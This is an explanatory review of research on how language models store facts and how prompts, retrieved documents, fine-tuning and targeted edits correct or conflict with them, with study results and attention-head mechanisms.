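# Correcting facts in language models: when prompts or later training contradict what the weights hold

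## Where does a language model keep a fact, and how can it be corrected?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The algorithm repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them one by one. If many documents continue the words "Apple's chief executive is" with "Tim Cook", training makes that continuation more probable, and the finished model can then name Apple's chief executive when asked. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for whatever a model can answer from its weights, with nothing relevant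 in the prompt.

A language model's training data stop at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so facts that change later go out of date in its weights. In April 2026 Apple (2026) announced that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists that model's release date as 9 June 2026 and its cutoff as January 2026. The model's training data therefore predate the announcement, and since September the answer its weights make most likely, Tim Cook, has been out of date. Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that answers about events after a cutoff may be inaccurate.

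*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Here the old triple is (Apple, chief executive, Tim Cook) and the new one is (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus). A correction is a statement that contradicts a fact the model holds and is meant to replace it; the older fact is the overridden fact. Even a simple change of chief executive affects several triples, since Cook also becomes executive chairman and Ternus joins the board. The notation also assumes that each subject and relation have only one right object, which is often false. Hase and colleagues cite a widely used test set that accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13 professions.

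### Where the fact sits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how an MLP recalls a fact. The model first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single internal feature, which then activates particular weights that add "plays basketball" to the representation passed to later layers. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that language models store facts at an information-theoretically optimal rate. They constructed MLPs that hold a given set of facts and, as a proof of concept, changed a transformer's facts by swapping one MLP for another.

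Correcting a fact in a language model may take more than finding a single location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, needed several layers to retrieve most facts, and these layers were often not adjacent. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model still to answer "German". They fed the skipped layers the internal activity from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, so that no information about Merkel could leak through. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer, that produced the same answer.

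The location also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traces recall mainly to early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models but to early attention layers in Qwen models, and finds no single design parameter that explains the difference. Because a fact is spread across the model, training that strengthens one path to "John Ternus" may leave another path to "Tim Cook" intact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this spread also explains why editing a fact often works best somewhere other than where researchers locate it.

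### The answer as a probability

A model does not output a fact. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks or samples from these. Two expressions cover most of what experimenters measure:

P(answer | question)

P(answer | question, context)

The first expression gives the model's answer from memory, and the second gives its answer when the prompt also contains relevant text. Context means all the text the model receives when it answers, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any retrieved documents and the conversation so far. For example, the question might be "Who is Apple's chief executive?" and the context a news item about the handover. Before any correction, P(Tim Cook | question) is high and P(John Ternus | question) is low. The news item has worked if P(John Ternus | question, context) is higher than P(Tim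 Cook | question, context). It need not be close to 1, but if "Tim Cook" keeps a probability of 0.1, plain sampling still returns the old answer about one time in ten.

A single question is not enough to test a correction, though. Someone who corrects a model's answer about Apple's chief executive also wants the right answer to "Which company does John Ternus run?", and wants the answer about Microsoft's chief executive to stay the same. Earlier work, as Hase and colleagues recount, calls related facts "entailed" if they should change with the correction and "neutral" if they should not. Hase and colleagues also point out that a model can express 80 per cent confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by giving a probability near 1 to a sentence saying it is 80 per cent sure. A correction that adjusts the answer's probability may not change the confidence the model states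 in words.

### Two routes for a correction

It is easier to put the correction in the prompt. A user can type it, or an operator can add it to the system prompt. Retrieval automates this by searching the web or a document store for relevant passages and adding them to the context. These methods don't change the weights, so the correction reaches only the conversations that contain it, and models do not always follow it. Once the text is gone, the model gives each answer to the question with the same probability as before.

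Further training changes P itself, for every user and every prompt. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on a large body of new text. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small addition to it. The model then computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA learns about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Knowledge editing changes chosen facts without general retraining, often by computing a targeted change to a few matrices.

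*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes drawbacks of each method. Editing can leave the model's knowledge inconsistent. Retrieval guarantees conflicts between the retrieved text and the weights, which still hold the old fact. Continued training takes a lot of computation and can damage what the model had already learned.

### New, changed and wrong facts

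"Updating a model's knowledge" can mean at least three tasks, which the literature often doesn't distinguish. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) separates three kinds of knowledge by comparing the original training text with newer text. New knowledge appears only in the newer text. Outdated knowledge is anything on which the two texts contradict each other. Time-invariant knowledge cannot conflict with the newer text, and it includes statements with a fixed date, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010.

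The Apple announcement contains both a new fact and a changed one. That John Ternus is Tim Cook's successor is new, because the successor relation had no object before. Who leads Apple is a changed fact. If a model says Cook became chief executive in 2009, its answer is wrong rather than outdated, because Apple gives the year as 2011.

Outdated facts and mistaken ones also differ in what should happen to the old version. Logicians separate belief revision, in which an agent adopts a new belief and must decide which old ones to discard, from belief update, in which the agent learns that the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, argue that much of the difference comes from how the statements are phrased. "The block is on the table" implicitly refers to the present and can stop being true, whereas "At time 0 the block is on the table" cannot.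 Similarly, "Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive" is no longer true, but "Tim Cook was Apple's chief executive in 2020" still is, and a good correction should leave it alone. There is nothing worth keeping in the mistaken 2009. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, point out that people who learned that Pluto no longer counted as a planet still knew that it once had.

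In next-token training, a sentence that names Ternus as chief executive raises the probability of his name by the same procedure whether the old answer was absent, expired or false. However, Clemente and colleagues found that simple classifiers could sort statements into novel, familiar and "dissonant" with high accuracy. The classifiers used summary statistics of GPT-2's internal activity and gradients (the directions in which training would shift the weights). A dissonant statement contradicts a stored fact, and training on one is a dissonant, or contradicting, update. The label covers both outdated and false stored facts, so a detector of this kind would flag the conflict without showing whether the old version should be kept with a date or deleted.

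### Three kinds of conflict

Once a correction exists somewhere, it can collide with the old fact in several places. Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, a division that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also adopts:

- Context-memory conflict: the context contradicts the parametric knowledge. A retrieved article names Ternus, and the weights favour Cook.
- Inter-context conflict: two pieces of context contradict each other, as when a search returns one article from 2025 and another from October 2026.
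- Intra-memory conflict: the weights themselves support different answers, so that "Who runs Apple?" yields one name and "Apple's chief executive is" yields the other.

From here on, the main subject is context-memory conflict. Intra-memory conflict also comes up as a side effect of knowledge editing, which Xu and colleagues list among its causes, because an edit can work for one wording of a fact and fail for another. Intra-memory conflict is also harder to manage from outside the model. A user can often shift a context-memory conflict by adding context, as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes, but a conflict within the weights shows up when the prompt contains nothing to adjust.

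Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two causes. The weights may be out of date, in which case the context is right, or the context may contain accidental or deliberate misinformation, in which case the weights are right. If a developer trains a model always to follow its context, the model can correct an outdated fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, but anyone who can plant a false document can also change its answers. Training the model to rely on its weights instead protects against false documents but leaves outdated facts uncorrected.

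### Forgetting, and the cycle of releases

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small neural network. They first taught it the 17 addition sums involving a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), then trained it on 17 sums involving a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five trials of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

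The explanation French reports is that a single set of shared weights holds everything the network has learned, which also lets it generalise. He adds that some networks that failed every test on the old material could relearn it very quickly, so failure did not always mean that the old learning had vanished.

Modern models retain what they have learned much better under realistic conditions. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web text from after each model's cutoff. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen general tasks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value, and five of the six improved on questions about news from before their cutoff. LoRA with a high enough rank matched training all the weights.

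On true-or-false questions about the earlier period, Llama-3.1-8B's net accuracy barely changed, but about one answer in six flipped, with 8.5 per cent going from right to wrong and 8.2 per cent from wrong to right. Only some 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in the training text were new to the crawl, and Öncel and colleagues say the revisited pages helped preserve older knowledge by rehearsing it. A batch of corrections includes no such rehearsal unless somebody adds it, and every item in the batch contradicts something the model has already learned.

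Developers train a model, release it, collect corrections and train it again. Each round is called a train-deploy cycle. A model's release date is a poor guide to which facts a cycle has picked up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's release date as 1 September 2026, the day of Apple's handover, but says its training data end in June. Text from before June can include the announcement of the handover, but it still describes Cook as Apple's leader. Anthropic's overview of its models lists the same June cutoff for the later Fable 5.2.

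### Why experimenters correct models with falsehoods

Real changes like Apple's are hard to use in experiments. An experimenter needs hundreds or thousands of them, each model has its own cutoff, and most models' training data are secret, so nobody can be sure that a given fact is missing from the weights. Experimenters avoid these problems by inventing corrections. They take a fact that the model has been shown to hold and contradict it, either by swapping a name in a true passage or by having a language model write a plausible passage for the false version. Clemente and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of about 17,000 facts with false counterparts. For facts that could not have appeared in any model's training data, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite real ones, so that a sentence about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux became "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan".

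Hase and colleagues observe that almost all tests of knowledge editing measure how well a method turns a true answer into a false one. Earlier work had already found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so success rates from such tests may overstate how well a method corrects errors. False facts also lack settled consequences. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, no one could check a model's answer about the new address, whereas anyone can look up what follows from Ternus's appointment.

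Prompt experiments record a failure to update when a model rejects a false statement in its context, even though its users may want it to do so. They may also exaggerate how often context contradicts what the weights hold. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that such conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real claims, and that synthetic test sets overstate their effect.

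Hase and colleagues see facts from after a model's cutoff as a partial remedy, because these facts are true and the model should not already hold them. Such facts test changed and new knowledge well enough, but Hase and colleagues doubt that the results would carry over to old misunderstandings. Those are also getting harder to study, because as models improve, their remaining errors are on specialist questions for which reliable answers are hard to collect.

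## Does a model follow a correction given in its prompt?

Two early studies of context-memory conflict found nearly opposite results. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla et al., 2021) found that models often kept their trained answer when a passage contradicted it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2023) found that models gave up their trained answer almost every time. The two groups wrote their false passages differently and tested different kinds of model, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

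Longpre and colleagues used entity substitution, replacing every mention of a question's answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question is whom the country fought in the First World War. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Their main model was T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. It returned the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and up to 75 per cent after fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

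T5 kept the old answer most often on questions from its fine-tuning data or close to them, so the test partly measured how well it had memorised answers it had just practised. To compare models, Longpre and colleagues used a memorisation ratio:

M = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

M is the share of answers that match what T5 memorised rather than the substituted passage, leaving out answers that match neither. On questions close to the training data, M rose from under 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But further training easily reduced it. Adding substituted passages to the fine-tuning data cut M from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared in T5's training data.

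Xie and colleagues objected to passages made by swapping one name for another, because the rest of the text may give the swap away. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a text about the American capital, the text still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer. One states that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website. The team tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and creative works. When the prompt contained only these passages, M, the rate at which a model kept its original answer over the passage's, was between 1.7 and 15.8 per cent. ChatGPT's figure of 3.7 per cent is the source of the often-repeated claim that models follow fluent evidence 96 per cent of the time.

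On their other test set, StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, M ranged from 2.6 per cent for ChatGPT to 44.9 per cent for Vicuna-7B, so "nearly always" is too strong there. When Xie and colleagues gave the models passages with substituted names on PopQA, the same models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, tended to keep their old answers. The way the passage was written therefore made a large difference even for the same model.

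Models also kept their old answers more often when the context contained support for both answers, as could happen if a web search for Apple's chief executive returned both old and new articles. With one passage supporting each answer, GPT-4 kept its old answer in 65.4 per cent of the cases where it chose between them. The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B kept its old answer 33.3 per cent of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8 per cent when it came second.

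*Memory vs. Context?* tested the effect of a fluent passage more widely, on 31 open-weight models. Its baseline was a single false sentence, such as one about a country's capital. Replacing that sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Fluent support does not fully explain the increase, because in Pythia, an older model family, a paragraph about plant cells placed between the false sentence and the question could have as large an effect. It raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's rate of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent. In Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the same paragraph often lowered the rate.

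Whether a model follows a correction can depend more on the wording of the question than on the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* compared a plain question-and-answer format with openings such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, that change alone shifted reliance on memory by 95 points (the paper's abstract says up to 80). How often a model follows corrections under a single prompt template is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in general.

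### Five models, one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argued in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the early studies disagreed because experimenters mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees one document and a question. In the second, the context also contains the model's own earlier answer or evidence for it. In the third, the instructions state which source to use. The study paired each of 450 PopQA questions with a false answer of the right type, stated in one plain sentence. It made 9,970 calls to five models, with no system prompt.

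The table gives each model's accuracy without a document, then the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The first four columns of figures cover all or nearly all of the 450 questions, and the last covers 100 of them.

| Model | Correct with no document | False sentence alone | After "You said …" | After answering in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
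| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Four of the five models followed a lone false sentence at least 96 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it about 14 points less often when the experimenter asked the question first, left the model's own answer in the conversation and then supplied the false sentence. DeepSeek's rate fell to 53.4 per cent in that condition, but about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, so the fall overstates how often it kept to its earlier answer. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said, within a single message, made almost no difference.

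Besides adding an earlier turn, the two-turn version opened its second message with "New source disagrees", a warning that was missing when the sentence appeared alone. Some of the 14 points may come from that warning. The models also answered between 38 and 60 per cent of the questions wrongly with no document, so the answer they kept was often wrong too.

Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, every model followed the false sentence in all the answers that gave one of the two names. When the models were told to rely on their own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the prompt, the rate fell to between 6 and 71 per cent, depending on the model. These percentages appear to leave out answers that gave neither name. The study's breakdown by popularity implies that, out of all 100 questions, Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the document 5 times, Gemini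 6, Llama 41 and DeepSeek 63. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, which gave the models a reason to doubt it as well as telling them which source to use. Even so, Gemini otherwise followed the document almost regardless of its earlier answer and mostly stopped when told to, so a developer or user can change this default.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between Longpre and Xie to fluency, but the new experiment didn't test that explanation, because every false statement in it was a short assertive sentence. The paper also gives Longpre and colleagues' result as 47 per cent across seven models, which matches neither of the two rates they report. A bare sentence could override a model's stored answer 99 per cent of the time, which shows that current models don't need a persuasive passage to follow a false statement. This fits Xie and colleagues'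 account in one respect, since a bare sentence has no leftover details, such as a mention of the Washington Monument, to reveal that the answer was swapped.

### Well-known facts

A model that has already answered is less likely to change its answer when the subject is well known. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia views, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. In the two-turn test, Claude's odds of following the false sentence were about 20 to 1 for the most obscure group and about 2.5 to 1 for the best-known group. GPT-5.5's figures were similar. Llama's odds fell from 5.5 to 1 to nearly even, and DeepSeek's fell from just under 2 to 1 to about 3 to 4. Gemini's stayed above 17 to 1 in all three groups.

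In a regression over the full range of page views, the odds of following the prompt also fell as views rose, by 31 to 40 per cent for each unit of log page views, depending on the model. If the logarithms are natural, the odds fell by roughly 58 to 69 per cent for each tenfold increase in views. The paper's discussion section gives 94.6 per cent as the rate at which GPT-5.5 follows false sentences even on famous facts, but the results table gives that figure for the obscure group and 71.0 per cent for the famous one.

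The usual explanation is that training has repeated well-known facts more often and fixed them more firmly. Llama's results support this. In the single-message test, it followed the false sentence on 83.0 per cent of the questions it had first answered wrongly, but on only 56.6 per cent of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant gap. *Memory vs. Context?* found a clear popularity effect in 17 of its 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest model it tested. Perhaps models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly. Or perhaps the paper's measure of popularity, word frequency in public text, is a poor match for word frequency in Qwen3's undisclosed training data.

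How often a fact changes may also matter. Augenstein reports that false context overrode facts that never change more easily than facts that change over time or are disputed, and that this distinction was a better predictor than popularity. Jeripity Venkata counted edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found that the count predicted nothing. But that test used PopQA, which asks mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so it was unlikely to detect an effect. If being well known and changing over time both make a fact harder to override, then the name of Apple's chief executive is hard to correct from the prompt.

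The evidence for the four influences is uneven. Instructions and wording have large effects in several model families. Popularity affects most models, but not some large ones. All five models followed the false sentence less often in the two-turn test than when they saw it alone, though Gemini's rate fell by less than two points. That comparison comes from one study and includes an added warning. None of the four influences depends on whether the correction is true.

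### Real documents that correct real errors

Whether a model should follow its context depends on the context. Its judgement would show in the difference between two rates:

P(follow | correction true) − P(follow | correction false)

A model that accepts 99 per cent of both true and false corrections scores zero for telling them apart. The studies so far measured almost only how often models accept false corrections, because the corrections they used were invented. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models accept true ones.

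The experimenters asked several models questions from six test sets without giving them a document, and kept the questions that a model got wrong. They removed cases in which the wrong answer did not really contradict the document, then asked again with the document in the prompt. For example, one model answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the experimenters gave it a biographical passage saying that he caught cholera. Each second answer was right, repeated the old error or made a new one.

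Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B repeated their old wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. But on average, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer in only 77.0 per cent of cases, and Mixtral 8x7B in 77.4 per cent. In about a fifth of cases, the document stopped the model from repeating its old error, but the model gave a different wrong answer. If we counted only how often the models abandoned their old answers, nearly all of these corrections would look successful.

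Kortukov and colleagues also found that a correction is more likely to fail if the document contains the model's wrong answer, an effect they call parametric bias. Many invented passages remove the old answer, so tests that use them can't detect this bias. The old answer often does appear in real corrections. For example, an article announcing that John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook has to mention Cook, probably several times.

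This experiment assumed that retrieval always finds a document containing the right answer. The models are also several generations old, so the 77 per cent is weak evidence of how well current models read. Augenstein describes work with documents collected for real fact-checking. In that work, models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, which tends to be assertive and to the point, and less use of long contexts. A model may therefore be less likely to follow a correction buried in a long report than the same correction on its own.

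### When the retrieved text is wrong

Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can retrieve documents that contain mistakes. According to *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the ClashEval test (Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how the balance between a model's memory and a retrieved document changes with the quality of the evidence. Chen and colleagues ran a harsher test using questions from TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions. They put the misconception itself into the context, for instance that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. With standard retrieval prompting, 15.0 per cent of the answers were correct. They present this as a worst case because real searches seldom return only the misconception.

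In a second, less extreme test, Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the supporting passages for 2,250 questions by swapping a name, shifting a date, introducing a contradiction or adding distracting evidence. Gemini then answered 63.0 per cent of the questions correctly with the altered passages and 44.7 per cent with no passage. The altered passages still helped on average, presumably because much of the remaining text was sound, and a model that ignored every suspicious document would lose that benefit.

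Gemini's accuracy rose to 73.5 per cent when it was told to use the context but override it where it conflicted with established facts. Chen and colleagues then had the model state the answer the context supports, state its own answer, compare the two, find the claim where they differ, and settle the conflict. This raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Nearly all the further gain came from cases with swapped names and contradictions, while results for shifted dates and distracting evidence hardly changed. The stepwise method also improved the accuracy of three Claude models by 2.2 to 4.6 points, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether those gains were significant.

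An instruction to override the context could make a model whose weights favour Tim Cook reject a true report about Ternus. Neither remedy helped much with shifted dates, which are also the kind of alteration most similar to a change of office-holder.

### Judges that reject the answer key

In some tasks the prompt defines what counts as correct, so the model has no reason to weigh it against what it learned in training. For example, developers often use one model to grade another's answers against a reference answer given in the prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answer with a different name and tested whether 13 judge models graded by the replacement. They paired each original and replacement reference with one candidate answer that agreed with it and one that did not, so there was always a correct verdict.

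GPT-4o graded answers to science questions from the SciQ test set correctly 98.5 per cent of the time with the original references, but only 49.8 per cent of the time when random answers of the same type replaced them. Accuracy fell most when the candidate and the reference were both the new answer, because judges marked the candidate wrong even though it plainly matched the reference. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference was the judge's own answer to the question, so an inability to follow the grading procedure does not explain it.

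Some of these results conflict with those from ordinary question answering. GPT-4o often graded from memory even when the prompt gave it the answer key and explicitly told it to use it, so an instruction to follow the context is less reliable in grading than the 100 per cent rates in the three-regime study suggest. The judges were also least likely to follow the key on facts that never change and most likely to follow it on fast-changing ones, the reverse of what Augenstein reports for models answering questions. The tasks and models differ, and neither study explains the contradiction.

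The judge experiment also gives some of the clearest evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. With random replacements on SciQ, Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points of accuracy, while the version trained to reason lost 13.8. GPT-5, another reasoning model, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four test sets. Lee and colleagues write that all judges show substantial drops, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's small losses.

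Asking GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to reason step by step raised its loss on the random SciQ replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points but reduced its loss when the replacement was plausible. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that spelling out the reasoning gives more weight to what the model learned in training when the conflict is large. In Chen and colleagues' test, where the model should have rejected the context, step-by-step prompting also lowered accuracy, by 2.8 to 5.4 points in the three Claude models. So such prompting does not simply make a model rely more on its memory.

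### Compliance without disclosure

A model that cannot tell whether a document is right could at least tell the user that the document disagrees with what it learned in training, which would help whether the document is a true update or a convincing error. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models do this (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They used 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer.

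In a multiple-choice version, the models chose the document's wrong answer more often than their own right one. Across these questions and two older sets of conflicts, the models openly mentioned the disagreement in only about a third of responses. They were misled most often on psychology questions, where they also gave the fewest warnings. When models mentioned the conflict, they usually kept the right answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and still adopted the false claim.

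Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning by default, so users may not see these mentions. Claude mentioned conflicts far more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim, whereas Sonnet 5 more often refused, especially when the stakes were high. A single following rate would not show this difference. These requests were all single messages, and Jeripity Venkata's longest conversations had two turns, so neither study shows what happens to a correction or a planted error over a long exchange. Luo and colleagues raise the possibility that a conflict introduced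 early spreads through later turns.

The models gave warnings much less often for documents that they themselves rated as more plausible. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Over the same range, compliance rose from about 80 per cent to almost 100, almost entirely because of Sonnet 5. The errors that the models passed on without a warning were mostly the ones that a reader would also be least likely to catch.

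## What decides between prompt and memory inside the model?

Suppose a model whose weights still favour Tim Cook receives the prompt "Apple's chief executive is John Ternus. Who is Apple's chief executive? Answer:". The computation that turns this prompt into probabilities for one next token is called a forward pass. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For position i and layer l it is

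x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where a is the attention layer's contribution and m is the feed-forward layer's. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the current position.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, worked out the order of events for questions about capital cities in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. If the Apple prompt works the same way, the pass has four stages:

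1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the words of the prompt. At "Apple" they add associations from training, including Tim Cook.
2. Attention heads carry the question to the last position, first the relation (chief executive) and then the subject (Apple). The model predicts the next token from the vector at this position.
3. In the later layers, some heads extract the remembered answer from the mentions of Apple, while others copy "John Ternus" from the prompt. Both add their results to the last position.
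4. The model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the contributions to each token's score also add up, apart from a rescaling before the last stage. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found the same additive pattern in ordinary recall, where some heads respond to the subject, some to the relation and some to both. If the total score for "Tim" is 0.2 higher than for "John", and every other token scores far lower, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

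To find the stages, Jin and colleagues disabled parts of the model and measured how the answer's probability changed. Disabling early feed-forward layers had a large effect, and disabling late ones had almost none. They also hid particular words from the last position by blocking its attention to them. When GPT-2 XL was going to give the remembered capital, hiding the false city made that answer more probable, but hiding the country's name in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore supported both answers, because naming the country gave the model another place from which to recall the real capital. A correction about Apple's chief executive has to name Apple, so it may also make the remembered answer more probable.

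When the prompt contained one sentence for each capital, GPT-2 XL gave the one it remembered 97.6 per cent of the time, mostly by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. This may partly explain why a document that mentions the old answer makes a correction more likely to fail.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had already looked for individual attention heads that promote each answer. They paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as one stating that the capital of Poland is London. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much its output added to the scores for "Warsaw" and "London". They called a head that consistently favoured the remembered city a memory head, and one that favoured the city in the prompt an in-context head.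 Later papers call the second kind a context head.

They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, so that it counted against the answers it had supported. With this change, the model gave the false city on 86 per cent of prompts, up from 26 per cent, and the real capital on 4 per cent, down from 43 per cent. The capitals of well-known countries, which had been harder to override, no longer were.

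Pushing the model towards its memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers from memory only from 43 to 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because feed-forward layers hold much of the stored knowledge. Jeripity Venkata cites later experiments in which feed-forward layers overwrote information from the context with stored knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) cites others in which certain neurons suppressed copying from the context.

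The memory head was also specialised. Its weights mainly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the prompt, and more that were neither. Adjusting this head would probably not help a model replace Tim Cook with a new name when asked who runs Apple.

Jin and colleagues removed groups of heads instead. To find them, they ran the model on a prompt that gave a false capital, then ran it again with that capital replaced by an "unknown" token. They then repeated the first run, replacing a single head's output with its output from the second run, and measured how much the scores changed. Across eight models, setting the most influential context heads to zero raised the average use of memory on capital cities from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. Removing memory heads raised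 the use of the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

Heads chosen using capital cities also affected other relations, but often less strongly. With its context heads removed, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.9 per cent of the time for capitals and 53.1 per cent for continents. Jin and colleagues did not test what else the models lost, and they warn that the heads may have other functions.

### Do heads keep their roles?

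Both studies mostly used short false sentences. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared these with coherent false passages, using a test set now known as ParaConflict. They ranked the heads of a Gemma model by how much removing each one helped the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a short false sentence. Two of the top four had the opposite effect with a coherent passage. Removing one of them raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. (Li and colleagues call these "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would be a memory head. They reverse under either name.)

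Interventions that worked separately could also interfere with each other when combined. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the single best head raised it to 0.12 and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Late heads use what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so changing an early head also changes what the later ones do.

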